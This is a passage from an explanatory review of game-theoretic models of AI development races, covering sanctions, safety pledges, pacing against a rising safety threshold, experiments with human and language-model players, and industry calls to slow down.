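The results hardly changed on a square grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbours. On scale-free networks, where most developers have few links and a few hubs have many, carelessness became much less common in the short-race trouble zone, especially when a developer's neighbours also tended to be linked to each other.

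A possible reason, judging by the payoffs, is that being copied hurts careless hubs and helps safe ones. Hubs compete in many races at once, so they can earn a great deal and attract imitators. When neighbours copy a careless hub, they become harder to beat, and at p = 60 percent the hub's payoff from each race falls from 61 to 31. When they copy a safe hub, its payoff from each race rises from almost nothing to 51. This explanation fits Cimpeanu and colleagues' finding that the network's advantage nearly disappeared when they divided each developer's earnings by its number of links.

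They also made some developers always choose safety, starting with those that had the most connections. In a short race with a 50 percent probability of disaster, converting these hubs greatly reduced carelessness among the rest. When the probability was 10 percent, and carelessness benefited the developers, it declined much more gradually. A regulator unsure of the risk could therefore focus on the most influential firms and do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

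In a long race, hubs had a stronger and less welcome effect. Placing one permanently safe developer in the largest hub was usually enough to make all 1,000 developers safe, even where they would have earned more otherwise. Such extreme influence probably depends on how readily developers in the model imitate successful neighbours. A smaller AI company might respond to a large rival's restraint by trying to overtake it instead of imitating it.

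### Sanctions and rewards

Because speed decides a short race, the group next studied developers that can change each other's speed, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). A safe developer can slow down a rival after seeing it work unsafely, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it, but loses some of its own speed by doing so. A developer can also give up some speed to help a safe rival go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

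Suppose a sanction slows both developers by the same amount. At v = 1.5 and W = 100, these are the probabilities of disaster above which developers that use sanctions can displace careless ones:

| Speed each developer loses | Sanctioning safety spreads above |
|---|---|
| **0** | 78% |
| **0.75** | 67% |
| **1.125** | 56% |
| **1.5** | 33% |

The strongest sanction stops both developers. A careless developer then gains nothing from meeting a sanctioning rival, while two safe developers still finish and share the prize. This removes the trouble zone even though the sanction slows the developer that imposes it as much as it slows the target.

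A sanction that slows the rival a lot and the sanctioner only a little can suppress carelessness even when the risk is so low that both developers would benefit from being careless. If it takes 1 from the rival's speed and only 0.3 from the sanctioner's, the careless developer slows to 0.5 and the safe one to 0.7, so the safe developer now wins.

Rewards avoid this problem but are harder to sustain. A developer that accepts help without giving any always does better than one that gives it, so few developers offer rewards for long. Rewards can still make it easier for safe developers to replace careless ones. If a reward raises the recipient's speed by 3 and lowers the giver's by 1.5, developers that give rewards can displace careless ones once p exceeds 44 percent.

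Sanctions usually reduce carelessness more than rewards do, except when rewards are both large and worth much more to the recipient than to the giver. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows the risk, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Both options depend on safe developers having considerable power over their rivals' speed. They might have little opportunity to slow down a leading AI company that has its own researchers and computing power.

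### Pledges before the race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers that each decide before a race whether to pledge to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs and then works unsafely faces a sanction that slows it down. Only signatories can be sanctioned, so a developer that refuses to sign can work unsafely without punishment.

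In the middle range of risk, the successful strategy is to sign, work safely with others who sign, and punish those who cheat. A developer using this strategy races unsafely from the start against a rival that refuses to sign, so the refuser gets no head start and has to split the prize, as it would with any other careless rival. Ignoring the small cost of making an agreement, signing is better than refusing when p exceeds 1 − 1/v, which is also when mutual safety is better for both. Pledging succeeds where conditional safety fails because a developer learns its rival's intentions before falling behind. At lower risks, developers that openly refuse to sign do best, so pledges do not suppress carelessness where it benefits the developers.

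The arrangement still needs a way to deal with developers that break their pledges, because they can survive if punishing them slows the punisher too much. In the model, having an outside institution impose the sanctions instead gives similar results. Han and colleagues argue that contracts could enforce the pledges without the extensive legal framework a windfall clause would require. That seems more plausible for companies under one legal system than for rival states, and it requires someone to detect broken pledges early enough.

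Private regulators might take on that job, but how governments pay them matters. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use an evolutionary model to compare two payment schemes. The first is a bounty, which pays regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies are likely to adjust their conduct to how hard regulators look, which leaves regulators with little reason to develop better tests. The second scheme, which the researchers prefer, pays regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) adds users to the model and also finds that regulators need an incentive to be reliable, either government rewards or a reputation worth protecting. It does not fully model the race between companies.

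Regulators can also control access to the prize. Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine maker cannot profit from winning a race until it has shown regulators that its product is safe, whereas an AI developer can usually deploy its system immediately. In a short race, denying the prize to half of all unsafe winners would have the same effect on developers' choices as raising the probability of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. That would be enough for safety to spread at v = 1.5, even if nobody had monitored the earlier rounds.

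## Racing against a safety threshold that keeps rising

In Han and colleagues' model, careless work is as risky at the end of the race as at the start, because safety research never progresses. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research does progress, so a capability that would be dangerous today becomes safe later. Two firms can avoid disaster completely if, for as long as they stay in business, they develop no faster than safety research allows.

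### The model

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, which sets how fast its capability grows. A safety threshold marks the highest capability that safety research can currently support. It rises at a fixed rate g, which is less than full speed. The hazard is zero until the more capable system passes the threshold, and then depends only on how far above it that system is. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

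A firm with capability x whose rival has capability y earns profits in proportion to

exp(αx − βy)

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's development lowers them. Firms discount future profits at rate r. Development itself costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh's main example has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1. If both pace, they advance at half speed and their profits grow at 0.5. Pacing is therefore a recurring safety cost that takes away half of each firm's profit growth at every moment. The model has no finish line or final prize.

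Suppose the firms start level at the threshold. Pacing for ever is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400

times a firm's initial rate of profit. Racing brings faster growth but also a hazard, which rises as the firms pull away from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as the real, rising one does. Racing is then worth

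1/(r − (α − β) + effective hazard)

In the example, the hazard rises by 6.41 for each unit of capability above the threshold. A race brings a 33 percent chance of disaster within half a unit of time and an 80 percent chance within one unit, when the hazard reaches 3.2. The effective hazard is only 0.9, because firms that discount at r = 3 care little about profits that far in the future. Racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345.

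### When firms race and when they pace

A firm that speeds up from pacing to racing raises its profit growth by (1 − g)α if its rival's speed stays the same. If the rival speeds up too, each firm's growth rises by only (1 − g)(α − β). These two quantities, 1.0 and 0.5 in the example, are the cutoffs between the model's three regimes.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races but never catches up | Result |
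|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Only racing is an equilibrium |
| **0.9** | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| **1.2** | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Pacing is an equilibrium, racing from every position is not |

Below 0.5, both firms do better when they both race than when they both pace. Neither would agree to pace forever, because a firm can always get at least the payoff from mutual racing by going at full speed, since its rival can go no faster. Between 0.5 and 1.0, both firms would prefer to pace together, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race regardless. Above 1.0, a firm that is ahead would rather pace even if its rival always races.

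These results assume that each firm bases its speed only on the current capabilities and threshold. If firms can also react to past conduct, a grim trigger can sustain pacing, but it does not lower the first cutoff. A low hazard also does not always rule out every alternative to racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that it does when r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, that expression equals 5 and r is 3, so the effective hazard would have to exceed 2.

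The firms could instead take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh show that this can leave both firms better off than pacing in the middle regime if the hazard above the threshold is constant and r plus that hazard is less than α. Each firm then gains enough from its own turn to wait through the other's. But taking turns risks disaster, so the arrangement that is best for the firms may not be the safe one.

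### Why a leader cannot bring about pacing alone

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, one firm is at the threshold, and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research while the follower continues at full speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

If the leader slows down and the follower also paces once it catches up, the leader's payoff is 0.370 relative to its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. If the follower keeps racing and the leader has to join in, the payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than racing from the start, because the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the follower to start pacing after catching up.

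While the follower is below the threshold, it has good reason to race, because its speed adds no danger and its progress raises its profits. Catching up quickly also reduces what the leader loses by waiting. In this model, racing by the follower is therefore compatible with cooperation, although an observer could easily mistake it for a refusal to cooperate.

When the effective hazard is 1.2, the leader in this example no longer depends on the follower's response to gain from pacing. Pacing until the follower catches up and then racing is worth 0.322 to the leader, compared with 0.313 for racing throughout.

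If two firms are exactly level and one slows down while the other races, the better system is just as far above the threshold as before, so the firm that slows down loses profits without reducing the danger. Mutual racing from a tie is therefore a Nash equilibrium at any hazard and at any rate of safety progress below full speed. Above the second cutoff, this equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because always racing would require a firm to race even when it was ahead and would do better by slowing down. How reassuring the third regime is therefore depends on whether one firm ever gets ahead, which would probably happen in practice because companies release systems at different times.

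### When the leader waits

In the pacing equilibrium, two firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. If they start slightly above it, both stop until safety research catches up, but if they start far above it, both race forever.

In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the point of no return is about 0.65 above the threshold. Safety research would take 1.3 units of time to close that distance, and the firms would face a high hazard for most of the wait. Two firms that set a common speed to maximise their joint profits would also race from there, so competition is not the cause. They would expect to lose most of the value of the future whether they raced or stopped. A public that cared about more than those profits would presumably still want them to stop.

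A leader also considers how far behind its rival is. At the threshold, the leader prefers pacing to an endless race only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a longer lead, it would give up profits for too long before the rival had any reason to pace too. Once the effective hazard exceeds 1.0, a leader at the threshold paces whatever its lead.

If the leader is already above the threshold, it may stop immediately and let both the follower and safety research catch up, or it may race a little longer first. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the second case with safety research that advances at 90 percent of a developer's full speed. Racing then adds only 0.1 to the leader's distance from safety per unit of time, while stopping removes 0.9, so the leader can keep its lead a little longer with only a modest increase in risk. In their example, the leader then stops, the follower catches up before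 safety research does, and both wait for the threshold to reach them before pacing together.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Any one of these changes can take the main example out of the middle regime:

| Change to the example | Starting value | Racing from every position stops being an equilibrium at about |
|---|---|---|
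| **Faster safety research (g)** | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| **Steeper rise in hazard above the threshold** | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| **Lower discount rate (r)** | 3 | 2.5 |

Faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, which by itself would encourage racing. It also raises the speed at which firms can grow safely, so racing offers less extra growth. Fudenberg and Koh find that the second effect is at least as large as the first, provided each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the one before. Under this condition, more safety research doesn't backfire in their model, although it can in the precipice model.

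Even so, faster research may not be enough. If the hazard rises by only 3 per unit instead of 6.41, racing from every position remains an equilibrium however close g comes to full speed. Patience matters because a race becomes more dangerous as it goes on, and patient firms give more weight to the later danger. If the hazard were the same at every distance above the threshold, the discount rate would not affect the cutoffs.

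### When rivals cannot see new capabilities

So far, each firm has always seen its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm reveals each system only by deploying it, after a fixed lag. Profits and hazard depend on the deployed systems. A firm can now break an agreement to pace and build a lead before its rival responds. If safety research moves at half speed, eight months of secret racing produces a lead equal to four months of full-speed work.

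Below the first cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and above the second it survives any lag, because racing wouldn't pay even if the rival never found out. In between, pacing survives only up to a critical lag. (This result requires a hazard that stays below the second cutoff however far the firms go, so the calculations here use a constant one.) With the main example's other values and a hazard of 0.9, secret racing is worth

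0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4 × lag)

This reaches the 0.400 that pacing is worth when the lag is 0.61 units of time.

The critical lag is hard to convert into calendar time. If a unit is one year, the critical lag is about seven months, but r = 3 then means a firm values a dollar of next year's profit at five cents. If firms instead discount at 10 percent a year, a unit is 30 years and the critical lag is 18 years.

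Values chosen with years in mind give a better idea. Suppose firms discount at 20 percent a year, safety research moves at half speed, α is 1 and β is 0.9. A firm's profits then grow at 10 percent a year if both race, but they multiply by 2.7 in a year if it races and its rival stands still. Payoffs are in multiples of current annual profit:

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Both pace | Both race openly | Critical lag |
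|---|---|---|---|
| **6%** | 6.7 | 6.3 | 1.7 months |
| **10%** | 6.7 | 5.0 | 8 months |
| **20%** | 6.7 | 3.3 | 23 months |

Real lags fall within this range. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it. With these illustrative values, pacing would hold under a six-month lag at a hazard of 10 percent but not at 6 percent.

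The lag could also grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper ones derived from it. Rivals would then see the products but not learn how capable the original was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders already know little about systems that companies use only internally.

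Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example to an evaluator working inside the company. In their model, knowing a rival's capability lets a firm respond before the rival has built a lead, whereas in the precipice model this knowledge can raise the risk. An evaluator who reported only whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace might provide most of this benefit.

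The lag version also assumes that a system poses no danger until the firm deploys it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* argues that internal models can be riskier than public ones, partly because staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. If so, a firm racing in secret would create danger before it made a profit. That would make secret racing less tempting, but harder for others to notice in time.

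In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped for good. Fudenberg and Koh find that each firm would then prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and both may develop the technology past the point where they would have stopped under perfect observation. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay, whereas in the pacing model a lag below the critical length does no harm.

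The critical lag stays the same over time in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but growing computing power could shorten it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would progress faster the later it started. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in.

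The leader must detect the breach and respond within that time, and a shorter time requires more costly monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on assumed national payoffs, and Gan holds the leader's opportunity to break out constant. But the mechanism depends only on growing stocks of chips, and it suggests that inspectors would have to work faster as a pause went on.

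### How far the assumptions matter

Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms. Suppose a third enters the main example and each firm's progress lowers both rivals' profits at the rate β. If all three raced, profits would not grow, because the damage from two rivals would cancel the gain from a firm's own progress. The first cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0, so pacing could be an equilibrium at any positive hazard. The second would stay at 1.0, because it depends on what a firm gains from its own speed. Adding firms would therefore give each one more reason to agree to pace, but no less reason to race if it expected the others to race. If the damage one rival had done were instead split between two, neither cutoff would move, though there would still be one more firm to monitor, as in the first case.

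The model leaves out development costs, which favours racing. If going at full speed used up a tenth of profits and pacing cost nothing, racing at an effective hazard of 0.9 would be worth 0.310 instead of 0.345. That is less than the 0.333 a leader gets by pacing in front of a rival that never catches up, so racing from every position would no longer be an equilibrium. The omission is important because frontier development is very expensive, although investors who pay for growth may not count the expense against a company for years.

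The firms also know the hazard. If one firm thought the effective hazard was 0.45 when it was 0.9, it would value racing at 0.408 and refuse to pace. Disagreement about the hazard can therefore prevent an agreement that both firms would want if they had the same information.

A mistake about the threshold is more insidious. Suppose both firms in the main example pace 0.1 above the true threshold, believing they are on it. They face a hazard of 0.64 and have an even chance of a disaster within 1.1 units of time. If they discovered the mistake but could not correct it, they would still do better by pacing than by racing, so the agreement would hold but would not be safe. In the model, pacing removes all risk because everyone can see exactly where safety research stands, which nobody can do for current AI systems.

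Because profits in the model grow exponentially, the value of racing without any hazard is finite only if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate of profits when both firms race. A firm whose profits doubled every year would need a discount rate above 69 percent. The model therefore describes a mature industry better than one in a boom, unless firms expect the boom to end.

### If firms had to fund safety themselves

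Safety research in the model advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, and nobody pays for it. If the firms had to fund it, each firm's spending would also benefit its rival, because both face the same threshold. In the main example, a research programme that raised g from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the value of pacing from 0.400 to 0.417, or by about 4 percent, for each firm. A programme that cost 6 percent of one firm's value would be worthwhile for the two together, but neither would pay for it alone.

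Racing firms would want the programme at least as much, since it would raise the value of racing by about 5 percent. But they might have to give up more for it. In Gan's model of three labs, safety research and capability research use the same chips. If a racing firm gave up a tenth of its speed to free chips for safety research, its profit growth would fall by 0.2, or by 0.1 if its rival did the same. A firm that paces at half speed has spare capacity that it could use for safety research without falling behind.

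The effect on the equilibrium depends on when research funding falls. Under the gentler hazard, which rises by 3 per unit, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.398. If each firm left the research to the other and g fell to 0.2 whether they paced or raced, pacing would be worth 0.357 and racing 0.366, so pacing would no longer be an equilibrium. If g fell to 0.2 only during a race, pacing would still be worth 0.400 and racing would be worth 0.366. Firms would then have a stronger reason to pace, but a race that started anyway would be more dangerous. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives some reason to expect safety to suffer in a race, because its firms fund safety and speed from the same budget.

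Free-riding is plausible for research that anyone can use. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply because its benefits spill over to others and its costs come upfront. Public funding might not raise the total much if firms responded by spending less. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) derives a comparable effect among firms that build products on one provider's AI model. In its formula, these firms cut their own safety spending when the provider spends more, but not by enough to reduce the total.

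In the same model, firms generally invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise industry profits, because they compete on it. This probably applies best to faults that customers can notice and compare. Customers have little reason to pay one company extra for lowering a risk of catastrophe that everybody shares, which is the risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

A joint fund would deal with the free-riding more directly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that governments could in effect make AI companies share the cost of safety research by requiring them to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its members. In the main example, two firms that split the programme costing 6 percent would each pay 3 percent and gain 4.

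## Tests of the models in experiments and in developers' conduct

Race models show what developers would do if they understood the game and followed their own interest. Evidence on whether anybody behaves that way is recent. In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment in which people played a short version of the race from *To regulate or not*, and a study in August put language models in the same race. The conduct of AI companies in 2026 is a third, much rougher test.

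### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played a company competing with a stranger's company for "technological supremacy". Before each decision, players could see both companies' progress, earnings, previous choices and risk. Whoever had advanced further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Each round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 points, so the prize mattered far more than the earnings from the rounds.

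A winner could still lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the pair's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had worked unsafely. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had worked unsafely in three of nine rounds faced a 20 percent risk. A player who finished second faced no risk of a setback.

Suppose players are either always safe or always unsafe. These are their expected points over a race of average length, with people's actual choices after the first round in the last column:

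| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | How often people chose unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 56% |

Unsafe work has a higher payoff than safe work until the maximum risk reaches 51.5 percent if the rival is safe, or 92.1 percent if the rival is unsafe. Below the lower threshold, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe, and above the higher one it is for both to be safe. Between the two thresholds, either outcome can be an equilibrium.

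People's behaviour changed much less than these payoffs did. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, unsafe work was always the better choice, yet people chose safe work 36 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose safe work more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference.

That null result fits the theory poorly, even though both risk levels lie between the thresholds. At 60 percent risk, safe work pays better only for a player who thinks the rival is at least 68 percent likely to be safe, while at 90 percent risk a 3 percent chance is enough. Hardly anybody should therefore have chosen unsafe work at 90 percent risk, but people still did so more than half the time.

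The higher rate in the 10 percent group is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the earlier results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in rates was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once they controlled for personal characteristics and paired players' influence on each other.

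The prediction changes if players can copy each other. Always working safely is then never an equilibrium, because the rival can work unsafely once, stay half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, one unsafe choice carries a risk of only 6.7 percent. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, the only equilibrium among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han consider is to start safely and then copy the rival. Against a rival that is always unsafe, this strategy finishes second and keeps 16.6 points over nine rounds, more than the 6.8 points it could expect from a tie.

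When payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, an evolutionary model with these four strategies predicts unsafe choices 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han match people's behaviour much more closely by giving payoffs very little influence. In their best-fitting version, a player comparing its strategy with one that earns 50 more points switches to it only 62 percent of the time. But if payoffs had no influence and all four strategies were equally common, half of all choices would be unsafe, which is close to what people did. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that the model describes how people decided.

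### Copying a rival and falling behind

People's choices were more closely related to what their rival had just done. If the rival had been unsafe rather than safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 times as high for players who had themselves been safe in that round and 2.7 times as high for players who had been unsafe. This resembles the conditional strategies in Han and colleagues' model.

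Some of this may reflect differences between pairs. In another analysis, which gave each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe work, the two figures fell to 1.3 and 1.8, and the 1.3 was no longer statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not show what caused a player's next choice.

They report that players who were behind chose unsafe work more often than players who were ahead, and they named the paper after this finding. Their regression supports a narrower claim. The table gives the odds of an unsafe choice, compared with those of a player who is level with the rival:

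| Choices in the previous round | One step behind | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Both safe** | 1.34 times | 0.74 times |
| **Player safe, rival unsafe** | 1.08 times | 0.93 times |
| **Player unsafe, rival safe** | 0.84 times | 1.19 times |
| **Both unsafe** | 0.81 times | 1.23 times |

After a round in which both players chose safe work, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe work. If a level player would choose it half the time, a player one step behind would choose it 57 percent of the time and a player one step ahead 43 percent. After choosing unsafe work themselves, players who were behind were less likely to choose it again than players who were ahead. Even the estimate for two safe choices is only just significant, and it loses significance if the analysis ignores players' first-round choices.

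*Humans Are More Diverse*, the August study, includes a further analysis of the same data, using a statistical model to predict people's decisions. The rival's last choice accounted for 48 percent of the weight in the model, and people's own position in the race for 14 percent. The model left most of what people did unexplained, scoring only 54 percent on a measure of accuracy where guessing would score 50.

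Their attitude to risk does not explain it either. Before the race, participants chose among six gambles, and those who picked the riskier ones were no more likely to work unsafely. A person's taste for gambling may therefore be a poor guide to how they will behave in a race.

The pattern after two safe choices fits the precipice model with known capabilities, in which the laggard takes less care than the leader. But the experiment left out the shared disaster that is central to that model. A setback hurt only the winner, so a rival's carelessness could harm players only by making them lose. Everyone had a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the unsafe work was due to competition. With £2 at stake, some people may have wanted to win for its own sake.

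### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares these people with seven language models: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played 30 two-player races against itself. These are the shares of unsafe choices for five of the models, with people's choices after the first round for comparison:

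| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4 nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at 10 percent and almost never unsafe at 90 percent. Its unsafe rate averaged 33 percent over the first five rounds, which implies that it was nearly always safe at 60 percent too. Claude Sonnet 5's unsafe rate averaged 22 percent.

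Claude Opus 5's choices came closest to the equilibrium analysis for players who are always safe or always unsafe. It was unsafe where that was the only equilibrium, and safe where mutual safety was stable and gave both players a higher payoff. Its task was easier than the one people faced, because it played against itself, a rival that tends to reason as it does, whereas each person had to guess what a stranger would do.

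GPT-5.4 nano averaged 54 percent over the first five rounds, close to people's 56 percent, but its sequences of play were different. The researchers compared all the races with eleven common sequences of choices and positions. People produced all eleven, while more than half of GPT-5.4 nano's sequences matched none of them. 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's sequences fell into three of the eleven, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Some of this contrast is unsurprising, because the human sample contained 340 people and each model is a single system that played many times.

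Instructions about risk affected the models much more than measured attitudes to risk affected people. The researchers told some models that they represented an executive with a particular appetite for risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The researchers also ran races of three, four and five players with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano chose unsafe work 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. The payoff rules gave players in larger groups more reason to skip safety. If everyone chose safe work, each player earned 0.33 points a round in a group of three and nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 points in a group of five. Neither model chose unsafe work steadily more often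 as groups grew, although a simple reading of the theory suggests that both would.

Without any description of an executive, GPT-5 nano chose unsafe work 20 percent of the time when it led or tied for the lead, 30 percent when it was in the middle and 33 percent when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, the order reversed: leaders chose unsafe work 63 percent of the time and players in last place 50 percent. The researchers suspect that this reversal is mechanical, because unsafe work moves a player into the lead. In the human experiment, the same problem makes it hard to isolate the effect of falling behind.

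A language model can also choose plausible moves without understanding the game. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time and an expected payoff only 17 percent. Much larger models may do better, but simulated races are weak evidence about real developers unless the players have been shown to understand the game.

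### Calls to slow down

AI companies have far more at stake than £2, and they know much more about their industry than the participants knew about a stranger. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development.

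Competitors who race while asking for a common slowdown are behaving as several models predict, including the prisoner's dilemma, Tan's model and, in its middle regime, Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Under Gan's formulas, a common rule more than triples each company's expected payoff if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, but raises it by only about a fifth if the probability is 25 percent. A company's enthusiasm for a common rule should therefore depend heavily on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

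The statements fit poorly with models in which the hazard is so low that both firms prefer racing, because such firms would want a slowdown only for reasons outside the model. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, who have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A leading firm might also want to reassure the public or shape a law that it expects anyway.

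A company gives up little by supporting a rule that has not yet taken effect, so it is hard to distinguish these explanations using its statements alone. A company that wanted protection from newcomers would presumably favour licences and other barriers to entry over limits on its own research. One that feared the race would accept a limit that restricted it more than its competitors, and would let outsiders check that it complied.

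### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. According to Gan, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and a team that checks whether those controls work. It also calls for an independent external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention the speed of development.

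The accord's content fits Gan's account of the industry well. Companies committed to safety work but remained free to move as fast as they liked, which is the freedom each would least want to give up alone. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Turning the four commitments into law would make them binding but would not change this incentive.

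The signing of the accord does not test that prediction. A test would have to compare the pace of development afterwards with what it would have been without the accord, and many other things affect that pace. The lack of a limit on that pace also does not prove that competition for the prize explains the companies' behaviour. They may have disagreed about the danger, feared antitrust law, or worried about foreign rivals that were not part of the talks, or the government may not have wanted a limit.

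Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the audits could still help if they revealed it. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results and sets no agreed pace for an auditor to check.

Han and colleagues' model of pledges gives another reason for doubt, because it relies on punishing those who break them. Without penalties, a company can sign the accord, cut corners and keep whatever it gains, although bad publicity or lost customers could act as a penalty.

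### What a pause can reveal

A company that pauses training loses development time, so a pause is better evidence of its incentives than signing a statement is. Race models differ on which companies should pause and how rivals should respond.

A promise to pause only while comfortably ahead fits the precipice model with known capabilities, in which a leader's safety level rises with its lead. It also fits Tan's model, where a leader can put safety first if its rival will not be able to deploy for a long time. But it fits poorly with the middle regime of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader at the safety threshold slows down only if its lead is short.

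How rivals respond to a slowdown is also informative. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals do too only if the prize is large enough compared with the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times each lab's other business, and with four, more than eight times.

A company may also pause for reasons unrelated to its rivals. After an accident or a security breach, it may need time to repair its systems, avoid lawsuits or reassure customers. It may also be unable to sell a system it cannot control. Such a pause would look like restraint, but would end once the company fixed the problem, whatever its competitors were doing.

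To tell these explanations apart, it would help to know whether the company stopped training its most capable systems or only delayed a release, whether it lost ground as a result, and whether it resumed when the problem was solved or when a rival caught up. Even then, a handful of pauses by a few companies could not establish which model is right.

### What outsiders can measure

Stronger tests would require measuring the quantities in the models. Outsiders can estimate how many months one developer leads another by comparing when their public systems reached similar test scores, but the precipice model expresses the lead as a fraction of the delay that full safety would cause.

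Suppose a company is three months ahead and enmity e is 1. If full safety would take six months, the capability gap is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If full safety would take two years, the gap and the safety level are both 0.125. Test scores can help estimate the company's lead, but nobody knows how long full safety would take, or whether any delay would be enough.

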